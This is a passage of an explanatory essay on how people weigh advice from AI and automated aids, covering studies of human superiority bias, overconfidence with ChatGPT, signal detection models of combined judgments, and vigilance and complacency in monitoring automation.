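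Expertise seems to make people more resistant to advice. Logg and others found that experts discounted algorithmic advice more than laypeople did. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea with a language model. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online participants to judge whether a tutor's reply to a student was effective praise, meaning praise for something specific, preferably effort rather than innate ability. Everyone judged 20 replies without AI and 20 in each of four AI conditions, which showed the AI's verdict alone, with a written explanation, with highlighted text, or with both. The AI's verdicts were right 80% of the time.

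The tutors were no better at the task than the online participants. Working alone, they were right 70% of the time and the online participants 71%, a difference small enough to be chance. With the AI's help, though, the tutors more often gave a wrong answer when its verdict was right:

| Condition | Tutors wrong when the AI was right | Online participants wrong when the AI was right | Tutors wrong when the AI was wrong | Online participants wrong when the AI was wrong |
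|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI verdict shown | 25% | 22% | 52% | 54% |
| Verdict only | 21% | 13% | 66% | 76% |
| Verdict and written explanation | 16% | 12% | 75% | 80% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 20% | 10% | 65% | 79% |
| Verdict, explanation and highlighting | 16% | 8% | 72% | 84% |

The difference between the groups was significant in every AI condition except the one with only a written explanation. The online participants also followed more of the AI's mistakes, but because it was right 80% of the time, following it more closely still made them more accurate overall. With its help, they averaged between 74% and 77%, while the tutors averaged between 70% and 73%, so both groups were less accurate than the AI alone.

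Chen and colleagues suggest that the tutors were skeptical of the AI or confident in their own expertise. The results fit this explanation, since the tutors had professional training but no advantage at this task. But the researchers didn't ask anyone to estimate their own accuracy or the AI's, so it remains a guess. The tutors were also much younger than the other group, with an average age of 22 compared with 39, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

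The table also shows that tutors deferred to the AI a good deal. On replies that the AI misjudged, they were wrong 52% of the time when working alone and 66% of the time after seeing its verdict. So the same people rejected some of its good advice and accepted some of its bad advice. Whatever they thought of their own expertise, it only partly protected them from the AI's errors.

### Overestimating work done with AI

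People who use chatbots can also overestimate themselves in a way that has little to do with feeling superior to the machine. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people attempted 20 logical reasoning problems from the US Law School Admission Test. They used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and had to send it at least one prompt per problem. On average, they solved 13.0 problems but thought they had solved 16.5. In an earlier study, 3,543 people working on the same problems without AI had averaged 9.5.

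This is a big overestimate, but it is an overestimate of what the person and ChatGPT achieved together. The researchers also asked participants how many problems they would have solved alone and how many the AI would have solved alone, so we can work out roughly how large their human superiority bias was:

| | Believed score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 11.6 | 9.5 (the earlier sample) |
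| ChatGPT alone | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| Difference | −6.1 | −4.2 |

The bias is −6.1 − (−4.2), or about −1.9 problems out of 20 (roughly −10 percentage points). The participants overrated themselves, but they overrated ChatGPT by more, so if anything they underrated themselves relative to it.

The calculation uses other people's scores to estimate what these participants would have scored alone. The average of 17.7 may also be somewhat too high, because the answers vary so widely that a few participants must have entered scores above the maximum of 20. But the bias would be negative for any average above 15.8.

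The two errors also have opposite effects. People who feel superior to the machine reject advice they should take, while people who overestimate the joint result see no need to check it. In this study, 59% of participants described relying heavily on ChatGPT, copying in questions and accepting its answers without much scrutiny. They could expect a high score without overrating themselves. If they believed ChatGPT would get nearly 18 problems right and they copied its answers, about 17 was a reasonable guess. With a model that did get 18 right, the same guess would have been slightly too low.

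Fernandes and colleagues also found that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappeared. Their evidence comes from a statistical model of the link between skill and self-assessment. In simplified form, it is:

actual share correct = Φ(skill)

estimated share correct = Φ((skill + bias) / noise)

Here Φ is the standard normal curve, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. The bias in this model is a general tendency to guess too high, which is distinct from human superiority bias. The noise term sets how closely people's estimates follow their skill. When it is 1, a person's estimate depends on her skill as strongly as her score does. When it is larger, everyone's estimates move towards the middle, so weak performers overestimate themselves and strong ones may underestimate themselves.

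In the earlier sample without AI, bias was 0.23 and noise was 1.78. With those values, someone who gets 16% of problems right thinks she got 33%, and someone who gets 84% right thinks she got 76%. In the ChatGPT sample, bias was 0.45 and noise was 1.01. With those values, the weaker performer thinks she got 29% and the stronger one thinks she got 92%, so the stronger performer now overestimates herself too.

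The difference is less dramatic in raw scores, but still significant. The lowest-scoring group overestimated its result by 4.5 problems and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since a person who solved 16 of the 20 problems can't overestimate by more than 4. Using the AI also reduced the measurable variation in skill, as more than half of the participants scored between 14 and 16, close to ChatGPT's own average.

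A second study, described in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025), makes the result more convincing. Researchers assigned 452 people to work with or without AI and offered a bonus to those whose estimates matched their scores. Again, the AI group scored higher and overestimated itself at all skill levels, even with the bonus, while the group without AI showed the usual pattern.

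*AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a statement from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology (HIIT), quotes the researcher Robin Welsch saying that higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence. This claim needs more caution, because in the research's first study, technical understanding of AI had a correlation of only 0.21 with overestimation, and the other two parts of the AI literacy scale had no significant correlation with it.

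Getting advice from AI may make people more confident. Colombatto and colleagues asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. When 200 participants could choose whether to see an AI's suggestions, those with less confidence in themselves and more in the AI were more likely to look. The researchers then randomly assigned 300 others to see the suggestions or not. Seeing them increased people's confidence in the AI and in themselves.

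Some of this added confidence may be justified, since those who chose to take the advice wrote more detailed plans. But the researchers had removed a key step from each set of suggestions, and people who relied on them often failed to notice. Koch (2026) argues more generally in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* that people using AI judge their own ability by the quality of what they produce with it. If so, the machine's work could raise people's opinion of themselves, and they might then feel superior to a machine responsible for much of their success. None of these studies followed people long enough to show whether this happens.

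People don't always overestimate themselves, with or without AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants on average scored higher on a six-question final test than they had predicted. They underestimated their scores by an average of 0.93 questions in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group with AI alone, but the differences between the five groups were not significant.

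### What corrects the belief

Paying people to judge themselves accurately doesn't seem to help much, as the bonus in Fernandes and colleagues' second study showed. That is unsurprising if people don't know which of their answers were wrong, because an incentive can make them think harder about their scores but can't give them that information.

Some interventions change what people do without helping them judge themselves more accurately. *Designing Against Deskilling* tested feedback meant to make people more aware of their own thinking. The feedback reduced how much they offloaded onto the AI but had no significant effect on how accurately they predicted their test scores.

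Feedback on actual performance is more promising. Koch cites a 2024 study by Ma and others in which people with better-calibrated self-confidence relied on AI more rationally. Feedback also helped people use the better aid in Wiczorek and Meyer's sorting experiment. Such feedback needs to cover both the operator and the machine, because an operator who learns only her own score still has to guess the machine's.

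It also needs to cover enough cases. If the inspector is right 69% of the time, her machine is right 84% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the machine will be right in about 70% of their disagreements over whether an image shows a fault. That is obvious over hundreds of disagreements, but over ten there is still about a 15% chance that she will be right at least as often as the machine and so keep her belief. He and colleagues' tutorial had only four questions.

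Even convincing feedback corrects only appraisal errors. In *Automation Usage Decisions* (2007), Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce combined such feedback with scenario training aimed at intent errors. After receiving both, 29% of people still turned down the better option, compared with 67% and 81% in the earlier experiments with feedback alone, although comparisons between separate experiments are rough.

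## What joint decisions lose when good advice is discounted

An operator can use a machine's verdict as evidence to adjust her own judgment, rather than choosing between the two. If she adjusts it too little, she loses accuracy. Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that deals with noisy yes-or-no judgments, provides a way to calculate the size of that loss.

### Sensitivity

Suppose we give each image a number for how faulty the product looks to the inspector. Faulty products score higher on average, but the scores vary, so some sound products look worse than some faulty ones. The theory usually assumes that the scores for faulty and sound products follow two bell curves of the same width. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the centers of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, so an inspector with a d′ of 0 can only guess.

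To reach a verdict, the inspector sets a cutoff and calls every image above it faulty. Moving the cutoff changes how readily she says "faulty", but it doesn't change the distance between the curves. Researchers can separate the two using her hit rate (the share of faulty images she calls faulty) and her false-alarm rate (the share of sound images she calls faulty):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

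Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. With a hit rate of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 31%, her d′ is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. If she then became more willing to say "faulty", her hit rate might rise to 84% and her false-alarm rate to 50%. Her d′ would still be 1, but her accuracy would drop from 69% to 67%.

The inspector is right 69% of the time, which gives her a d′ of 1. Her machine is right 84% of the time, which gives it a d′ of 2. These values assume that half the images show a fault and that neither the inspector nor the machine favors either answer. Accuracy is then Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

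### Combining two judgments

Now suppose the machine shows her its score for each image as well as its verdict. She can multiply her own score by a weight w_h and the machine's by a weight w_a, and add the results. For this combined score, the centers of the two curves are w_h·d_h + w_a·d_a apart. If her errors are unrelated to the machine's, they partly cancel out, and the standard deviation is √(w_h² + w_a²). Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives their joint sensitivity:

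joint d′ = (w_h·d_h + w_a·d_a) / √(w_h² + w_a²)

Only the ratio of the weights matters. The result is highest when each weight is proportional to that party's sensitivity, which gives a joint d′ of √(d_h² + d_a²). For the inspector and her machine, it works out like this:

| Weight on her evidence | Weight on the machine's | Joint d′ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 84% |
| 0.33 (ideal) | 0.67 (ideal) | 2.24 | 87% |
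| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.12 | 86% |
| 0.57 | 0.43 | 2.00 | 84% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.46 | 77% |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 69% |

She is a much weaker judge than the machine, but combining her evidence with the machine's at the ideal weights still gives better results than the machine alone. Getting the weights somewhat wrong makes very little difference. She does worse than the machine alone only when she gives her own evidence more than about 57% of the weight, and at 80% she scores 10 points lower than she would with the ideal weights.

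In the original example, she thought she was right 80% of the time and the machine 75%, a bias of 20 points. If she weighted the evidence optimally for those figures, she would give her own about 55% of the weight and still be right between 84% and 85% of the time. To justify giving her own evidence 80% of the weight, she would have to believe that she was right about 84% of the time and the machine about 60%, a bias of 39 points. A moderate human superiority bias therefore lowers her accuracy a lot when she picks one verdict and discards the other, but very little when she combines the two well.

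### Correlated errors and yes-or-no advice

These percentages assume that half the images are faulty and that neither party leans towards one answer. If faults were rare, the best cutoff would move and the percentages would change, but the formula for joint d′ would still hold.

The assumption of unrelated errors matters more. The same glare might fool both the inspector and the machine. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) raises this problem for scientific work, where people and AI systems may rely on the same literature, datasets or conventional assumptions. If ρ is the correlation between the two parties' errors, the best they can do together is:

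best joint d′ = √((d_h² + d_a² − 2ρ·d_h·d_a) / (1 − ρ²))

If the inspector's errors and the machine's had a correlation of 0.3, the two together could reach 85% accuracy, compared with 87% if their errors were independent. At a correlation of 0.5, the best joint d′ is exactly 2, which the machine reaches alone, so she should give her own evidence no weight. If she kept to the 80/20 weights at that correlation, her accuracy would be 74%, compared with 77% if the errors were independent.

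Many machines give a verdict but no score. *Calculating Optimal d′ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to *Leaving money on the table*, describes the best response, which is to move one's own cutoff after each verdict. When the verdict is "faulty", the inspector should also answer "faulty" unless the product looks very sound to her. Doing this perfectly would make her right about 85% of the time, less than a percentage point more often than the machine. She would overrule it on about 3 images in 100, and she would be wrong in about 40% of those cases.

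Researchers commonly measure disuse by the rejection of correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, defines under-reliance this way. By this definition, even the ideal inspector sometimes under-relies, because she can't know which of her objections are wrong. A better measure is how far a person's accuracy falls short of what the best policy would have achieved.

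### Sorting orange dots from blue

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured this shortfall. Participants judged whether orange or blue dots were more common in images where the split was only about 52 to 48. They judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that had a d′ of 3. They knew the aid was right 93% of the time, and they learned after every image whether their own answer was correct.

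The three experiments had 40, 37 and 36 participants. In the first and third, the aid gave a verdict and a number for the strength of its evidence. In the second, it gave only a verdict. The third also awarded points for correct answers. In all three, people were right about 84% or 85% of the time alone and about 90% with the aid, but they would have been right more often if they had always copied its verdict.

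Bartlett and McCarley compared the results with seven rules that people might have used. The last column of the table gives the difference between the d′ each rule predicts and the d′ people achieved, pooled across the experiments:

| Rule | How it works | Predicted minus actual d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Weight each party's evidence by its sensitivity | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Weight both equally | +0.92 |
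| Optimal cutoff shift | Move one's own cutoff by the right amount after each verdict | +0.69 |
| Either is enough | Answer "orange" if either party thinks so | +0.46 |
| Best decides | Always follow the more sensitive party | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | In disagreements, follow the aid 93% of the time, at random | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | Settle disagreements at random | −0.27 |

People did better than if they had settled each disagreement by coin flip, but worse than under every other rule. They did only slightly worse than under probability matching, and that difference could be due to chance.

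Participants also seem to have ignored the numbers showing how strong the aid's evidence was. The aid raised d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 in the experiments with those numbers and by 0.55 in the one without. Equal weights would have worked almost as well as ideal ones, so difficulty in finding the right weights is not a good explanation. Even a crude rule, such as following the aid when its number was high, would have used some of the information. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that people may have avoided the effort of reading and remembering the number.

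It is less clear what people did instead. Probability matching came close to predicting their sensitivity, but the aid's verdicts swayed them far less than that rule implies. Two other accounts fitted the data about equally well. In one, people moved their cutoff in the right direction after each verdict, but only about half as far as they should have (0.54 and 0.60 standard deviations from neutral, when the ideal was 1.19). In the other, people deferred to the aid at random, each at their own rate, anywhere from never to always. Bartlett and McCarley favored the first account, partly because the second implies that people had no tendency in common, which seemed unlikely.

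### Aids that are better or worse than the person

Wiczorek and Meyer tested whether overconfidence explains such shortfalls in a product-sorting experiment, giving one group of students an aid that was better than they were and the other group a worse one. Working alone, the students had an average d′ of 1.79. The better aid had a d′ of 2.6, but students using it without feedback reached only 2.0, which was not significantly better than working alone. With feedback after each decision they reached 2.48, still slightly below the aid's d′. Students with the worse aid, whose d′ was 1.05, fell to 1.6 with or without feedback.

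An aid that is less accurate than its user can still improve her decisions. If the aid's errors were unrelated to their own, these students could have gained about two percentage points by following its advice only when they were unsure. Instead, they lost nearly three points, which is roughly what would happen if they followed the aid on about a quarter of the products regardless of what they saw.

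Wiczorek and Meyer had expected overconfidence to play a part, and some of their results fit this. On five-point scales, students rated their confidence in their own decisions at 3.48 and their trust in the better aid at 3.35, although the aid was clearly more accurate. But students with more confidence in their unaided decisions did not follow the aid less or do worse with it. Students who trusted their aid more after training, however, were somewhat more likely to follow its "pass" verdicts (a correlation of 0.31) and had somewhat higher joint sensitivity (0.32).

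Feedback raised students' confidence and left their trust about the same. The later confidence ratings are hard to interpret, however, because the students were rating decisions they had made with the aid's help.

Wiczorek and Meyer concluded that overconfidence was probably not the main cause. They suggested that people treat the task as teamwork and so feel they should contribute something themselves and also take some of their partner's advice. This would explain why the students used the better aid too little and the worse one too much, whereas a belief in their own superiority would explain only the underuse.

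The experiment is weaker evidence against overconfidence than this conclusion implies. Its five-point ratings, like those in Patton's warehouse experiment, aren't estimates of accuracy. The students had also all practiced with feedback before giving their ratings, which may have removed much of any initial overconfidence. Overconfidence could matter more among people who never learn how often they are right.

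### When the aid improves or the task gets harder

According to *Leaving money on the table*, the shortfalls are large with reliable aids and hard tasks because people don't depend more on an aid when it gets better or the task gets harder.

The weighting formula shows how large this effect can be for an inspector who gives her own evidence 80% of the weight, whichever machine she uses. With a machine that is right 60% of the time, she falls less than a point short of the ideal. With an 84% machine she falls 10 points short, and with a 93% machine 14. Her loss grows as the machine improves even though her weighting stays the same, and her opinion of herself need not change either.

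In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also varied reliability and difficulty. Students judged whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse, alone or with suggestions from an aid that was right either 82% or 50% of the time. The researchers tested the two kinds of aid in separate sessions in the first experiment and mixed them at random in the second.

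The better aid helped mainly with difficult shapes. It raised accuracy on these by only about one point in the first experiment, which could have been chance, but the improvement in the second was significant. This is compatible with the finding that people fall furthest short of the ideal on hard tasks. An aid can help more on those tasks, so people can gain more from it and still waste more of its help.

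The aid that was right half the time was no better than a coin toss, so the students should have ignored it. But in both experiments, they gave correct answers more slowly with it than when working alone. Correct suggestions from either aid also did not make their decisions more efficient, according to a measure based on the whole range of response times. Zhang and colleagues may have understated how much students over-relied on the better aid in the first experiment, because they excluded four of the 36 students for scoring below 50% on difficult shapes when that aid was wrong. Some of those four may have been following its suggestions.

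### Showing the reasoning or the confidence

If people give advice too little weight because they can't tell when it is good, explaining the advice might help. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each mission. A "Recommender" suggested one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. Each student did 100 missions with little information about the Recommender's reasoning and 100 with a detailed display of how it had scored each vehicle. When the Recommender was wrong, it had missed a factor such as rain or miscalculated that factor's effect, and the detailed display showed the mistake.

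The detailed display helped people tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, raising d′ from 1.81 to 2.15, and made correct decisions about a second faster. People accepted more of the correct recommendations, up from about 86% to 91%, but were no better at rejecting incorrect ones (72% and 73%). They also leaned more towards agreeing. Seeing the reasoning therefore reduced disuse but not misuse, even though the mistakes were on the screen.

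About half of the students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90% or 60% confident. They agreed with it more often when it was highly confident, but the labels made no difference to overall accuracy. On highly confident missions, they accepted more correct advice (91% against 87%) but rejected less incorrect advice (64% against 74%).

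The labels also could not have helped much, because an ideal user with the same sensitivity as the students would have improved by only about two percentage points. That user would have leaned towards agreeing about twice as strongly as the students did on missions labelled highly confident, and about as strongly as they did on the others. As in the dot experiments, people moved their cutoff in the right direction but not far enough when the evidence for the machine was strong.

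More transparency doesn't always help. In a simulated naval radar task in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, an aid that directed people's attention was useful, but transparency did not improve performance.

### Results across many experiments

The best-known summary of how people and AI perform together is a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g, like d′, expresses a difference in standard deviations. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from the meta-analysis in which accuracy was 55% for people alone, 69% for people with AI and 73% for the AI alone.

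According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), human-AI combinations did better than the human alone when the human was the better of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

People who always put too much weight on their own evidence would produce this pattern. The inspector's 80/20 weights leave her 7 points below the more accurate machine. If she were right 84% of the time and the machine 69%, the same weights would put her 2 points above her own unaided accuracy. We would expect this pattern from disuse, but we can't tell from it whether people believed they were better or just had a fixed habit.

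*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the losses in the 2024 results came in decision tasks, while content creation showed gains. It also notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect. This raised the possibility that the problem was fading as AI improved.

Newer evidence suggests otherwise. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. They covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone by a similar margin (g = 0.53), but again did worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.35).

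The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. Those experiments could show that AI helped people, but not whether people improved on the AI. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combinations, because whichever party scored higher in an experiment will sometimes have done so by luck. Humans checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

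Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Dividing the work this way avoids some of the difficulty of weighing one judgment against another. But Vaccaro and colleagues describe these comparisons as exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Does discounting advice mean feeling superior to it?

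These shortfalls have many possible causes, so they don't prove human superiority bias, and neither does disuse. *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, separates several of these causes. People may fail to take in the information, take it in but revise their beliefs too little, hold the right beliefs but choose the wrong action, or misunderstand what the task rewards.

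People in detection tasks adjust too little even when no machine is involved. When signals become more common, or one kind of error becomes more serious, they move their cutoff in the right direction but not far enough, which researchers call the "sluggish beta" phenomenon. Bartlett and McCarley's participants responded to their aid in the same way, so a general reluctance to adjust, rather than a feeling of superiority to the machine, could account for much of what they lost.

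People may also not combine the evidence at all. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Kneeland and others in which people seemed to switch between the machine's advice and their own view from trial to trial. Someone who follows the machine on a random half of trials has an accuracy halfway between her own and the machine's. For the inspector that is about 76%, close to what she would get from the 80/20 weights. She could switch like this even if she knew the machine was better.

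McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reports that people working with an aid were much less efficient than pairs of human collaborators. This is mixed evidence on whether people are simply bad at combining judgments. If they were, human pairs should do just as badly, but two people can often discuss how sure they are, and they may be closer in ability than a student and a machine with a d′ of 3.

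Ability matters because human pairs also lose out when one partner is much better than the other. Wiczorek and Meyer cite a 2010 experiment by Bahrami and others in which unequal pairs did worse than their better member, and *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency* likewise predicts a benefit only for partners of similar sensitivity. The weighting formula shows that this can happen even when neither person feels superior. A pair that weights both partners' evidence equally does better than its better member alone only if the weaker member's d′ is at least 41% of the better one's, so equal weighting can also be a mistake.

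Beliefs do seem to matter in some tasks. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports an experiment in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same face, with help from a face recognition algorithm. Those who trusted the algorithm more relative to their confidence in themselves gained more from it, as we would expect if human superiority bias were holding the others back. But even people who said they trusted the algorithm did worse on average than the algorithm alone, and they were more likely than the others to go along with its mistakes.

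## What happens to attention when people only watch

People in the advice experiments always had their own judgment to compare with the machine's. Someone who only watches a machine has to notice a fault before she can judge it, and she tends to get worse at noticing faults as her shift goes on. How much worse she gets depends heavily on what else she has to do.

### The first half hour

Bainbridge took her half-hour limit on visual attention from the psychologist Norman Mackworth, whose research in the 1940s was connected with the wartime work of radar operators. In his clock test, a pointer moved around a blank dial in small, equal steps, about one a second. Occasionally it moved two steps at once, and the observer had to press a key. Over a two-hour watch, observers missed more double steps after the first half hour than during it.

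This is the vigilance decrement, which researchers have since found in many other tasks. It usually appears within 20 to 30 minutes, though in some tasks it appears in as little as five. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on the crews of armored vehicles, describes people as poorly suited to watching for infrequent signals, particularly after disrupted sleep.

An observer may detect fewer signals over time because she has become more reluctant to report them, even if she can still tell signals from noise as well as before. Suppose she starts by catching 84% of the signals and raising a false alarm on 16% of the other events, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 2. An hour later she catches only 69%. If her false alarms have also dropped, to 7%, her d′ is still about 2, and her greater reluctance is reasonable once she has learned how rare signals are. If her false alarms are still at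 16%, her d′ has fallen to 1.5, which is a much clearer sign of failing attention.

### Too little work, or too much

Researchers disagree about why attention fails. Pattyn, Neyt and colleagues (2008) set out the two main explanations. One is that the task gives people too little to do, so their arousal drops and they withdraw their attention from it. The other is that watching uses up their capacity to attend, until they can't keep up the effort.

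The underload and overload accounts lead to different predictions. If monitoring underloads people, they should find the task easy but dull, and a more demanding version should hold their attention better. If it overloads them, they should find the task tiring, and a more demanding version should make their attention worse.

The traditional view was that attention declines because watching is too undemanding, which is called underload. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, cite a 1975 study that supports this view. People doing air traffic control tasks in that study reacted more slowly and performed worse if they reported being very bored. Mackworth found in 1950 that amphetamine reduced the vigilance decrement, which also suggests that low arousal is part of the problem. But in 1982 Davies and Parasuraman pointed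 out that heart rate and skin conductance, two standard signs of arousal, don't reliably rise and fall with vigilance. Overload could also explain the amphetamine result, since a stimulant might increase the mental capacity that watching uses up.

In a 2008 review, *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews made the case for overload using people's ratings of their own workload, neural measures and reports of stress. People rate vigilance tasks as demanding and finish them less engaged and more distressed than they began.

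High effort ratings are weaker evidence against underload than they seem, because forcing oneself to pay attention to something dull also takes effort. Stronger evidence is that people lose more engagement and become more distressed when the task is harder, whereas an underloaded person should welcome a harder task.

Helton and Russell (2015) add that the overload account is about specific mental resources for controlling attention, and is distinct from the idea that people run out of willpower in general. They also describe attempts to combine the two accounts. A combination seems plausible because monitoring tasks differ so much. In the clock test, there is an event to judge every second, and an observer who looks away may permanently miss a signal. In many control rooms, the displays hardly change for hours and the operator can read a newspaper between checks. Overload is the better-supported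 explanation for the first kind of work, but much of the evidence for it has little bearing on the second.

People often describe passive monitoring as a state of low engagement. Someone may be in that state late in a watch even if she had enough to do at the start. If watching has exhausted her, an extra task to keep her alert will make her monitoring worse.

### When the operator has other things to do

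Most operators have other tasks besides monitoring, and these change the problem. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 adults ran a simple flight simulation. They kept a target centered with a joystick and managed the fuel in several tanks by hand, while an automatic system watched four gauges for them.

Each ten-minute block had 16 gauge faults. When the automation caught one, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, so the participant could catch the fault only by looking at the gauges. The participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

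For some participants, the automation caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 of 16 or 9 of 16. For the others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. In the first block, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the faults missed by the automation they caught. In every later block, the participants whose automation varied caught significantly more. After the fourth block they caught over 80%, while detection in the constant group stayed low.

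The researchers turned the automation off for the last 20 minutes to simulate a total breakdown. The group accustomed to constant reliability improved but still caught fewer faults than the other group, even though both had been about equally good at doing the task by hand.

Surprisingly, attention was no worse when the automation's reliability was constant at 14 in 16 than when it was constant at 9 in 16. The poorer system missed seven faults every ten minutes, which gave participants good reason to distrust it, but they still overlooked many of those faults. Parasuraman and colleagues explained this with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer. People who repeatedly meet something in the same form settle on a view of it early and stop examining it, but they can't settle on a view of a system that keeps changing. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment didn't measure what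 participants thought of the automation. A change in reliability might also attract attention simply because it is a change.

The instructions probably made the neglect worse. The researchers told both groups to focus on the joystick and the fuel, and also to supervise the automation. Because the instructions were the same, they can't explain the difference between the groups, but they may have lowered detection in both.

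Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 people in all. The first has the same design as the 1992 experiment and may well be the same one, so it shouldn't count as a replication. After about 20 minutes, detection was substantially worse when the automation's reliability was constant than when it changed. In the second experiment, people only had to watch the gauges. They were very efficient at catching the faults the automation missed, and it made no difference whether its reliability was constant or changed.

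The competing tasks caused the failure in the flight simulation, not watching alone. This is nearly the opposite of the boredom described in the underload account. But it doesn't mean that pure watching is safe, because sessions lasted only half an hour and people had a fault to catch on the gauges every few minutes, while a control-room operator may wait weeks for one.

### What poor monitoring costs

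The harm done by poor monitoring depends on how good the automation is. If the automation catches a share r of the faults, and the operator catches a share p of those it misses, then together they catch:

joint detection = r + (1 − r) × p

Here is what this gives for an operator who catches 30% of what the automation misses and for one who catches 80%:

| Share the automation catches | Inattentive operator (30%) | Attentive operator (80%) |
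|---|---|---|
| 87.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% |
| 99% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| 0% (total breakdown) | 30% | 80% |

When automation is very reliable, the two operators get almost the same results from day to day, so neither they nor their managers would have much reason to notice a difference. The difference shows when the automation breaks down, because the attentive operator is then far more useful.

### Complacency

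This kind of failure is usually called complacency. In 1976, a coding manual for NASA's database of aircraft incidents defined it as self-satisfaction that leads someone to stop being vigilant because they wrongly assume that all is well. Later researchers focused less on attitudes and more on attention. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treats attention as central to both complacency and automation bias. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) summarizes the resulting definition, under which an operator is complacent when she is monitoring an automated system, checks it less often than she should, and performs worse as a result.

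How often she should check is the difficult part. Checking takes time from other work, and the rarer the faults, the less there is to gain from it. Suppose each check costs k, faults arise at a rate of f per minute, and an unnoticed fault costs h for every minute it lasts. If she checks every T minutes, a fault will go unnoticed for T/2 minutes on average, so her costs per minute are:

k/T + f × h × T/2

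These are lowest when T = √(2k / (f × h)). If a check costs 1 unit, an unnoticed fault costs 10 units a minute, and there is one fault every 100 minutes, she should check about every four and a half minutes. If the machine improves to one fault every 10,000 minutes, she should check about every 45 minutes. An observer might call her complacent for checking a tenth as often, even though she had adjusted correctly.

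This simple model assumes that every check finds any fault there is, but it shows why a missed failure is poor evidence of complacency. Someone who checks at the best possible rate will still miss some failures for a while. Merritt and colleagues note that some researchers want to compare people's checking with an optimal rate instead, because inferring complacency from a missed failure is partly circular.

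Eye-tracking studies record where people look while they monitor automation. In the studies that Merritt and colleagues review, people who missed automation failures looked at the automated display less than those who caught them. Moving that display to the center of the screen didn't eliminate the missed failures, so people can apparently have a gauge in front of them and still not take in what it shows.

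In other studies from the same review, more reliable machines seem to encourage complacency, although the two constant levels of reliability in the 1992 experiment made no difference. In one study, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that neither expertise nor simple practice removes the problem.

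Trust also matters, but a busy operator may neglect her automation even if she has a low opinion of it.

### Thoughts that drift

Even with nothing else to do, people may stop paying attention because they start thinking about something else. Having thoughts unrelated to the here and now is usually called mind wandering. In the doctoral thesis *Mind wandering dynamic in automated environments and its influence on out-of-the-loop situations*, Gouraud (2018) tested whether automation encourages mind wandering.

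In three experiments, non-experts did an obstacle-avoidance task and, when prompted during it, reported where their attention was. In sessions longer than 45 minutes, their minds wandered significantly more when an automatic system avoided the obstacles than when they did so themselves.

The system's reliability made no difference to this mind wandering. If people's minds wandered because they thought the system could manage without them, they should have wandered less with an unreliable system. The result suggests that losing the active role was enough to make people's minds wander. It is also consistent with the gauge experiment, in which people watched a poor system as inattentively as a good one, as long as its reliability stayed constant.

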